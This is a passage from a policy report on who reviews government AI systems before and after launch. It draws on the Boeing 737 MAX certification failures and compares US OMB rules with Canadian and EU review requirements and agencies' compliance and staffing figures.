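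People sometimes report bad news about their own work, as the builders of the Colorado benefits tool did, but the design of their trial gave them little choice.

### Pressure on the people doing the review

A reviewer who finds a flaw still has to report it. When Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The chief project engineer and the general manager told the House committee that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed undue pressure as a significant issue. The survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed.

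Even moderate reluctance to speak up can cancel out much of a teammate's skill. In the invented example, the teammate finds eight of the 20 flaws that the builders missed. If the teammate reports only six of those to the agency, 14 of the original 100 flaws stay unreported, and the teammate is less useful than the unskilled outsider.

Some of the alleged pressure at Boeing was crude. The FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties over the treatment of representatives at Boeing's South Carolina plant, alleging that managers harassed them to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal (2020). The FAA also alleged that Boeing refused to interview a well-qualified manager for a promotion because the manager had reported undue pressure. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations, the FAA announced.

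Colleagues can also discourage a reviewer without making threats. In 2015 an authorized representative at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into it, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. According to the House committee, neither concern reached the FAA.

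Both questions were about the failures that later brought down the two aircraft. Representatives with inside knowledge had spotted the danger more than two years before the first crash, and an FAA engineer who knew less about MCAS might never have noticed it. Better reviewers would not have helped much, because the representatives' concerns did not reach anyone with the power to act.

The committee also found that in 2017 a representative knew that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. The representative did not tell the FAA, even though the approved design required the alert. The committee counted four cases in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests: the description of MCAS, the ten-second test, the repeated activation and the faulty alert. It acknowledged that not all four cases broke FAA rules. The Department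 of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that the representatives were "adequately independent".

One argument for keeping reviewers close to builders is that distance encourages concealment. German officials, for example, described project teams trimming their plans before compliance staff saw them. The MAX case partly supports this argument, but the harmful distance there was between the representatives and the FAA. The international panel found that Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for representatives to raise concerns directly with the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

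Company employees did the reviews under both systems, so the reviewers were close to the builders in both. The new system changed who appointed them and whom they could easily talk to. This is one engineer's recollection, and it does not prove that the old system caught more faults. But it suggests that an agency should care at least as much about whom a reviewer reports to as about where the reviewer works.

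Information also got lost inside the FAA. Its test pilots knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, but they did not tell other FAA offices. Officials in one of those offices had allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and they learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation for airliners but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers can still select the employees who act for the FAA, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49* now requires the FAA itself to approve them. The FAA must also appoint safety advisers who communicate with these employees throughout a certification, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*.

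The law forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with this work, and those who do are personally liable to civil penalties. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning employees duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. An employee who experiences interference must report it to an office within the company, which must investigate and pass the report to the FAA. Congress also repealed two provisions from 2018 that, as Elias explains, had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

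These changes are meant to manage a conflict of interest. Disclosure alone would have added little, since the FAA already knew the representatives worked for Boeing. The Act gives the representatives a protected way to object and punishes people who pressure them. Its weakness is that their first report still goes to their employer.

Pressure continued after the reform. In 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The law had not prevented the pressure, but the regulator found out about it, and the reviewer had reached an unwelcome conclusion.

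### Trust in a sound review

A self-review can be correct and still fail to persuade anyone. Suppose the developer of a benefits model tests it carefully and rightly concludes that it treats claimants fairly. A claimant who loses a payment asks who checked the model, and the agency has to answer that its developer did. The claimant cannot tell this careful review from a lenient one, so the agency may have to pay for a second review that finds nothing new.

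Boeing's later history gives some idea of what is lost. The FAA used to let the company do the final checks on each finished aircraft, but it took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA agreed to give the work back in full only in July 2026. So government inspectors spent years doing work that Boeing's staff might have done properly for at least part of that time.

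To decide whether to trust Boeing again, the FAA had Boeing's inspectors and its own take weekly turns checking finished aircraft from September 2025. It concluded that the two groups were making similar findings. An agency could test AI developers in the same way, by having them and outsiders take turns reviewing similar systems. But similar findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because both groups may miss the same problems. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them, and checking finished aircraft takes less judgment than deciding whether a new design is safe.

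### Who controls an AI evaluation

An outside evaluator can also depend on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the computing and model access. It also requires that evaluators be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time.

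The study covered twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. They received credit as co-authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the cases studied, evaluators who designed tests but did not control the resources to run them had partial independence at most.

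That finding follows partly from the definition of independence, which already includes the ability to run tests. Adan and colleagues did not measure whether dependent evaluators missed more flaws. But their distinction between setting the rules of an evaluation and contributing material to it is useful. For example, the benefits agency could appoint an outside reviewer but let the developer supply the fraud labels and the program that calculates recall. Even if the reviewer added many test cases, they would still be using the developer's definition of success.

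The earlier research that Adan and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and many rigorous audits require more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it or facing legal threats. Meredith Whittaker, one of the scholars they cite, argued in 2021 that dependence on industry resources can compromise researchers' findings even when nobody censors them. An auditor who needs the developer's permission to return the next year also has a stake in the result.

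### How far the comparison with government AI holds

Self-review was only one cause of the MAX disaster. The House committee also blamed Boeing's technical errors, poor communication within the FAA, and FAA managers who overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. From 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers' employees often did more than 90 percent of certification work, US airlines had only one passenger death. The committee's staff thought this safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, but it is also evidence that self-review can work for years in a field with strong engineering standards.

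The benefits agency's developers have less money at stake than Boeing did, because the agency has no aircraft to sell. But its position is worse in another respect, because the developer, the reviewer and the official who accepts the risk may all answer to the same agency head. The FAA was separate from Boeing and could refuse it a certificate or fine it. If the agency head wants the model launched, a reviewer has few places to take an objection.

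Mistakes are also harder to see in a fraud model than in an aircraft. Two crashes in five months forced regulators to ground the MAX around the world. A bad fraud model harms claimants one at a time, and people whose payments stop may never learn that a model flagged them. But the agency can switch the model off in a day and go back to its old method, while the grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months.

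Aviation reviewers also have more to measure against, such as the four-second assumption about pilots. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI, because the technology changes so fast. A fraud model is simpler, but someone still has to decide how many honest people it may wrongly flag. The more a review depends on such judgments, the more it matters whether the person making them built the system.

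## What do government rules say about who may review a system?

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress wrote detailed rules on who approves aircraft reviewers and who may not pressure them. The rules on reviewing US government AI are much shorter. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that oversees agencies' spending and programs. OMB bars a system's developers from one review before launch, but it does not expressly bar deployers from any review.

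OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) set the first rule under President Biden. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, the memorandum that the benefits agency now has to follow.

M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which guides federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply it. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) says that M-25-21 takes precedence wherever the two documents differ. OMB also issued a memorandum on language models in December 2025. According to Government Executive (2025), it covers the accuracy and objectivity of the models' answers and tells agencies to make their contracts comply.

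### From a reviewing office to a single reviewer

In 2024, OMB assigned the review of a system to the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board, or another office that already did testing and evaluation. The reviewer "must not have been directly involved in the system's development". It had to read at least the impact assessment and the results of real-world tests, and make sure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks.

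The Executive Office of the President now requires an independent review by someone inside the agency who "has not been involved in the development". The reviewer only comments on the impact assessment and no longer has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews before launch | Chief AI Officer, oversight board or testing office | A reviewer within the agency |
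| Who may not do it | An authority directly involved in development | A person involved in development |
| What the review must do | Check that the system works and that benefits outweigh risks | Identify concerns or gaps in the impact assessment |
| Review after launch | At least yearly, with an authority outside development and operation | Periodic, with no rule on who does it |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |
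| Who decides that a listed use falls outside the rules | The Chief AI Officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |

The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it drops the word "directly". In 2024, for example, a data scientist who had spent an afternoon advising the benefits team on missing wage records could have argued that this was not direct involvement, but that argument is harder to make now.

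But the 2024 test applied to a whole reviewing authority, while the 2025 test applies to one person. If the agency's analytics office built the fraud model, that office could not have been the reviewing authority under M-24-10. Under M-25-21, an analyst from the same office who worked only on other projects can review the model, even one who reports to the same manager as the developers. Like the skilled teammate in the invented example of 100 flaws, this analyst may share the developers' blind spots. OMB's rule prevents self-review but does not address shared blind spots.

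OMB also doesn't say what "the development" refers to. It almost certainly means development of the AI, but the phrase appears in a list of what the impact assessment must contain, so an agency could reasonably wonder whether someone who helped write the assessment may review it. An agency that wants to exclude such reviewers would have to say so in its own policy.

The reviewer may also see less than before. M-24-10 required agencies to show the reviewing authority the test results. M-25-21 also requires testing, but it does not list the results among the assessment's required contents. It does call for metrics or qualitative analysis to support the expected benefit, so the assessment may include some results. But a reviewer could satisfy the rule without seeing the benefits model's 90 percent recall or asking where the fraud labels came from.

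### An adviser without a veto

M-25-21 doesn't explicitly give the reviewer the power to stop a launch. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but doesn't have to answer them.

M-24-10 contained no explicit veto either. But it barred agencies from using an AI system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, so an official who overrode a negative finding would have had to explain why. The closest equivalent in M-25-21 is an instruction to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", and the agency decides what counts as proper.

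A footnote in M-25-21 encourages agencies to assign risk acceptance to officials who are "accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use case". In the benefits agency, this would be a manager whose job includes reducing fraud. There is a good argument for this choice, since the manager knows the program and must answer for any harm, but the manager also has the most to gain from the launch. If the reviewer writes that the model's true recall is probably closer to 60 percent than 90, the manager can sign anyway, as long as the comment stays in the file. An auditor might find it a year later, which gives the manager some reason to take it seriously.

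OMB's current rule, M-25-21, does not require reviewers to know anything about AI, so a procurement lawyer with no technical background is as eligible as a statistician. It does require Chief AI Officers to have "significant expertise in AI" and officials who accept risk to be trained. The earlier rule, M-24-10, also set no skill requirement for reviewers, but it assigned the work to people who were likely to have some skill, such as the staff of an existing testing office.

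The reviewer must also work within the agency. A university statistician could advise on the benefits model but could not be the required reviewer. A large department has plenty of choice because OMB counts the whole department as one agency, so the reviewer can come from a different bureau. A small agency may struggle to find a reviewer, since it may have only two data scientists, both of whom built the model.

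### Deployers and the governance board

For reviews before launch, both memoranda define an independent reviewer as someone who did not help develop the system. If the head of the claims office asked for the fraud model and promised savings from it but did not help build it, neither memorandum expressly prevents them from reviewing it.

M-24-10 required less independence than its phrase "independent evaluation" suggests. It allowed the Chief AI Officer to do the evaluation, but also made that officer responsible for advocating AI's benefits within the agency and to the public. When the White House called these officers "AI advocates" in 2025, it was emphasizing a duty they already had. The other evaluator the memo named was an oversight board, and OMB required agencies' governance boards to include officials who implement AI in program offices.

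M-25-21 requires those officials only "when relevant", alongside permanent members for areas such as privacy, civil rights, law and cybersecurity. It also drops M-24-10's requirement that the full board meet at least twice a year and its suggestion that the agency's inspector general have a seat.

Deployers have knowledge that a board needs. Someone from the claims office can say whether investigators have time to check each flag properly or tend to accept the model's output on a busy day. But that person's role on the board becomes a problem when it decides on their own system. The provisions on boards in the two memoranda don't require members to step aside in that situation or bar a system's developer from membership, so an official who could not be the independent reviewer of the fraud model could still vote on it.

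### After launch

M-24-10 did keep deployers out of one task, overseeing the recurring reviews of their own systems. Agencies had to review each covered system at least once a year and after any significant change to the system or its use. Each review had to include a new real-world test and oversight by an internal authority "not directly involved in the system's development or operation". The claims office could still supply the figures for the fraud model.

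M-25-21 requires testing and "periodic human review", where feasible, to look for harm and declining performance. It does not say how often this should happen or who should do it, so the developer may monitor the model they built, and the claims office may report on the tool it relies on. If fraudsters change their methods and the model starts to miss them, the developer and the claims office will probably notice first, but they also have the most to lose from switching it off.

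The current rule, M-25-21, does not explicitly require a new independent review each time an agency updates its impact assessment. An agency could infer that requirement, because it must update the assessment periodically and the assessment must include the results of an independent review. But it could equally well attach the original reviewer's comments to every later version.

### Systems that never reach a reviewer

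M-25-21's exemption for small, short pilots lets an agency test a system before the review. The agency must let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. Amsterdam's five-month pilot of its welfare model, which involved real applicants, would probably have qualified. An agency is unlikely to offer an opt-out to people it suspects of fraud.

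M-24-10 encouraged pilots with strong safeguards as a final stage of testing, but exempted only narrower activities, such as controlled tests and trials of a product before purchase. The current exemption makes some sense because a small trial can produce the evidence a reviewer needs. But the agency chooses the people for the trial before an independent person reviews the risks.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive the review after finding, in a written assessment of the particular system, that requiring it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The grounds were the same in 2024. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons, so a waiver is fairly easy to notice. The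 publication rule does not mention pilots.

The least conspicuous way to avoid review is to decide that the system is not high-impact. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that the rules did not cover a listed use, and the decision required a documented risk assessment. Now an "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the Chief AI Officer, who may reverse it. That official could be the manager who wants the tool. As with waivers, the agency must publish a summary, but the Chief AI Officer has to send the determination to OMB only on request.

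OMB presumes that AI used in hiring decisions is high-impact. But OPM advises that AI that screens résumés, or even ranks candidates, is typically not high-impact if an official examines the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion. OPM reasons that the official's judgment then justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for it. OPM also offers model wording for these determinations and for waiver requests.

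OPM requires agencies to treat a use of AI in hiring as high-impact if officials simply ratify what the AI produces. Agencies must also verify, before deployment and periodically afterward, that AI-assisted rankings apply veterans' preference correctly. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

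The "independent review" in OPM's memo is mostly an official reading one applicant's file rather than reviewing the system. Suppose a screening tool overlooks relevant experience in 10 percent of military résumés and 2 percent of civilian ones. A careful official may correct the errors in the files they read without noticing that the tool fails veterans five times as often, because seeing that requires comparing many files.

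Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally positive because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he worried that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be covered by the safeguards. Several agencies had used similar logic in their latest public lists of AI systems.

The benefits agency might likewise argue that the model's score is not the principal basis for stopping a payment, because an investigator decides whether a claim is fraudulent. But the score is why the claimant is under investigation. The argument depends on whether opening an investigation is itself an action with a significant effect. OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, which suggests that it expected investigations to have such an effect. If an official at the agency disagrees and the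 Chief AI Officer lets the decision stand, the model can go live without an independent reviewer.

A claimant could do little about this under M-25-21, which governs agencies' conduct and creates no rights for the public. It also does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its minimum practices.

### NIST's framework and Canada's peer review

M-24-10 encouraged agencies to go beyond its minimum requirements by drawing on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which is where the advice about using internal experts who were not front-line developers comes from. The framework asks for more than M-25-21 does, because it calls for experts and extends their work beyond the launch. However, it is less strict than M-25-21 about who counts as a developer. For example, the manager who supervised the fraud model's data scientists was not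 a front-line developer, but would have difficulty claiming no involvement in development.

Canada has a binding rule that focuses on expertise. For all but the lowest-impact systems, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to consult "qualified experts" or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The experts can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations, specialist vendors or an official advisory board.

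Canada's 2023 directive does not expressly bar a system's developers from reviewing it. Only the Canadian government's guide to peer review treats their involvement as a possible conflict of interest. The reviewer must disclose the conflict, and the department must mitigate it or find another reviewer. A Canadian department therefore has some discretion over who reviews its own project, while M-25-21 excludes the developer outright.

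In most other respects, Canada expects more of the review. Departments fill in a questionnaire that rates each system from 1 to 4, and under the guide, the number of reviewers depends on that rating.

| Impact level | Minimum number of expert reviewers | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 and 3 | One | One |
| 4 | Two | Two independent reports |

Each reviewer needs at least five years of relevant work experience, although a department may accept a mix of education and experience. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce the department's results, so they still rely heavily on tests that the developers ran.

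Canadian reviewers begin by checking the department's questionnaire answers against the evidence. If the two don't match, the reviewers should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. They can therefore object that a department has understated a system's impact, whereas an American reviewer normally starts after someone else has classified the system as high-impact. But a system that a department wrongly places at level 1, the lowest level, gets no reviewer who could correct the mistake.

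The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. Under the guide, the department should also write a response that lists its changes or explains why it rejected a recommendation. Under these rules, the manager of the benefits program could not leave the comment about recall unanswered in a file. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the reviewer's comments or reply to them.

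According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, among other things. The guide still describes peer review as a requirement of the directive.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which covers public authorities as well as companies, relies much more on developers' own assessments. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A public agency that builds a model for its own use is usually a provider. Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

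For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system. It checks that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that the development process matches it. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. This procedure does not require a reviewer separate from the developers, so the data scientist who built a benefits model could do much of the checking.

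The Act treats biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, more strictly. If the provider has not fully applied the relevant official standards, an outside assessor known as a "notified body" must examine the system. If it has, it can choose between outside assessment and its own. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI. This excludes deployers as well as developers, which M-25-21 does not do.

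One advantage of European self-assessment over the American review is that the provider must measure its system against detailed legal requirements. Technical standards will spell out these requirements. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). National authorities can also investigate a system later. An American reviewer is more independent of the developers but has no comparable standard for deciding whether the fraud model is good enough.

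None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require a European benefits agency to carry out even the self-assessment, although data-protection law still applies to its use of claimants' records.

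## Do agencies have the experts, and are the reviews being done?

OMB's rule on independent review works only if an agency can find someone who understands the system, did not help build it and has time to study it. Agencies were already reporting a shortage of AI expertise in 2024, and in 2025 they lost more than a tenth of their total staff. By the April 2026 deadline for the reviews, agencies had publicly reported a completed review for only a small share of their high-impact systems.

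### Chief AI Officers with a second job

The Chief AI Officer has to organise the reviews, but most of these officers also have another job. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), a Stanford-led team that again included Daniel Ho, searched public records on 266 agencies as of October 2024. They found a named Chief AI Officer at 80 of them. Of these officers, 89 percent already held another senior post, most often chief information officer (29 percent) or chief data officer (15 percent). Just over half had worked in technology outside government, though few of those seem to have specialised in AI.

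The second post can create a conflict of interest as well as a shortage of time. A chief information officer usually runs an agency's IT, so in the benefits agency that officer might manage the data scientists who built the fraud model and also choose who reviews it. OMB's rule does not expressly forbid this, as long as someone else does the review.

Most agencies also asked for little or no money for the new work. About 65 percent made no specific request for AI funding in their fiscal year 2025 budgets. The others, excluding the Defense Department, asked for an average of $270,000 to support their Chief AI Officers, which might pay for one or two experienced employees. Agencies could have used existing funds instead, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that budget uncertainty may have discouraged requests. But 28 of the 42 agencies that filed plans for complying with OMB's 2024 rules named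 barriers to using AI responsibly, and a lack of resources and expertise was among the most common.

The officers' duties have not shrunk since then. The Department of the Interior (2025), for example, expects its Chief AI Officer to organise the reviews and help train the department's workforce.

### Staff losses and new hires

Federal agencies then cut their workforces. GAO found that 22 large agencies had nearly 256,000 fewer employees at the start of 2026 than a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD*. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined.

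Those figures cover every kind of job, so they don't show how many AI experts left. The "technical" category is little help, because it includes dental assistants and data-entry staff, its jobs generally don't require a college degree, and most data scientists would be in another category. People in "technical" jobs made up 43.6 percent of those who left the Defense Department in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025.

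Job advertisements are more direct evidence. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 184 federal listings that mentioned AI skills in 2021 and 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 until the study appeared in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Listings don't show how many people were hired, and the counts may not be exactly comparable, but agencies were clearly looking for fewer AI specialists while reporting many more uses of AI.

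The Biden administration expected to hire about 250 people with AI and related skills by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. Many recruits were still on probation when the cuts began in 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Brookings could not determine how many of them lost their jobs.

The Trump administration has its own program, the US Tech Force, which brings people from industry and elsewhere into government for two years. These recruits could make good reviewers because they had no part in building an agency's existing systems. But someone who came from a vendor might have to assess a former employer's product, and a reviewer who leaves after two years takes their knowledge of the system with them. Brookings considers fixed-term hiring useful but argues that agencies also need to invest in long-term staff.

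Some agencies may not employ anyone who built the system under review. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72 percent of the deployed systems whose developers the agencies identified. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more high-impact systems than any other civilian agency, has had trouble hiring and developing an AI workforce, according to GAO.

Staff cuts also affect the daily checking of AI after launch. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference where speakers discussed keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the AI's work as it goes along. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said the department no longer had the resources or contract support to do this. He would let AI agents run unattended only if they had minimal access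 to other systems and the agency had strong risk management and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), favoured keeping people in the loop.

Rojas's remarks matter for independent reviews, though he is one official and was not talking about them. Agencies often avoid these reviews by arguing, as OPM does for hiring tools, that a person makes the final decision. If cuts leave that person no time to read the record, the system needs an independent review.

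### Responsible AI at the Defense Department

The Defense Department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." In October 2026 GAO reported on how well the department was carrying it out. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads AI adoption across the department and oversees Responsible AI. The military services and defense agencies do most of the practical work on their own systems.

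The CDAO's office has a Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that its job was to reduce policy barriers and to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Like the civilian Chief AI Officers, the division has to both encourage the use of AI and look for reasons to be careful with it.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026. The ten were supposed to include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about GAO's findings. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

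The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each of the three filled positions. The division doesn't review every system, so this ratio doesn't measure its workload, but three people cannot give much help to all the offices that do the reviews. A lack of money alone probably doesn't explain the vacancies, since the department proposed $435 million for AI work and operations under the CDAO in fiscal year 2025.

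The department may also have trouble finding the experts it already employs. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The recommendation was still open in May 2026. Without a list of these staff, a manager who needs a skilled reviewer from outside the development team has to rely on personal contacts.

The department's main forum for sharing advice on Responsible AI is a working council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning how other parts of the department worked while setting up their own oversight. The council now meets again but has no charter, so it has no fixed duties or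 meeting schedule. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes a survey in which GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. But three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after launch, and four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. Ten chosen cases cannot represent the whole department, but they show that an organisation can set up an oversight body before it has identified a system's risks.

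In August 2025 the department also moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The officer had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the department's earlier AI center, said the move would tell the military that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would bring AI research closer to the people who use the results.

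Both sides were arguing mainly about how fast the department would adopt AI. Oversight could also improve or suffer. The Responsible AI staff may find it easier to get information from researchers and engineers who answer to the same under secretary. But if they object to a system those engineers want to launch, the objection has to pass through the under secretary before it reaches the deputy secretary. Boeing's reviewers had a similar problem when company managers stood between them and the FAA. Congress could restore a direct reporting line, as it did in the 2024 defense authorization act for the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the military.

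The department has also changed what it means by Responsible AI. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy defines the term as using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy also calls for an "AI first" force and sets new development timelines.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, but in late October EconoTimes reported that GAO still listed them as open and had set no completion date.

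### The April 2026 deadline

Civilian agencies have to report more in public. Each year they publish an inventory of their uses of AI, from early development to retirement. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive puts the increase from 2024 at 105 percent and Brookings puts it at 69 percent, apparently because they started from different totals for 2024. The inventories do not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

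Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact. VA, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) accounted for 384 of those. OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply the required practices, including independent review, to their high-impact systems or stop using them.

Many agencies were not ready for the AI risk management deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but NASA's updated inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that the agency was still developing its monitoring.

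The Department of Energy reported one of the few waivers in any inventory. Its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department also classed the tool as not high-impact, so it needed neither a review nor a waiver. Either the department changed the label later, or someone filled in a field that did not apply.

The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not yet met all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

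Judging by the Justice Department's earlier reports, some of its offices were far behind. Before the deadline, the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, so an independent reviewer there had no finished assessment to examine.

### Counting the reviews

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register that AI Analytics built from OMB's data file, counts what agencies reported about the safeguards on all 445 high-impact systems.

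| Required practice | In place | In progress | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |

Agencies reported a completed independent review for 37 of the 445 systems, or about 8 percent. A system with a blank answer may still have been reviewed, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an answer only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed, and many of the 445 were pilots or still in development. The rows of the table are also nearly identical, which suggests that agencies either answered all the safeguard questions about a system or skipped them all.

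At most 37 deployed systems had a completed review on record in OMB's file. The percentage is unknown because the register does not break down the 445 by stage. Brookings looked at deployed high-impact systems separately and found that more than 85 percent lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards.

The true number of reviews is probably higher now, because some agencies updated their own inventories after the deadline. VA filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, which include tools that help doctors read the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. OMB's combined file may not reflect all these changes.

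The government reported much better figures at the end of 2024, under the Biden administration's rules. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* that agencies had completed independent evaluations for more than 70 percent of the AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. But 206 of the 227 uses in that category had extensions of up to a year to meet the rules, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Independent evaluation was among the requirements for which agencies most often sought more time.

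Both statements can be true. If more than 70 percent of the 227 had an evaluation, at most 68 did not, and the other extensions must have been for something else. The later share of reviewed systems, 8 percent, is not comparable with the earlier 70 percent because it counts every blank as a missing review and includes systems that had not launched. The two administrations also defined the review differently.

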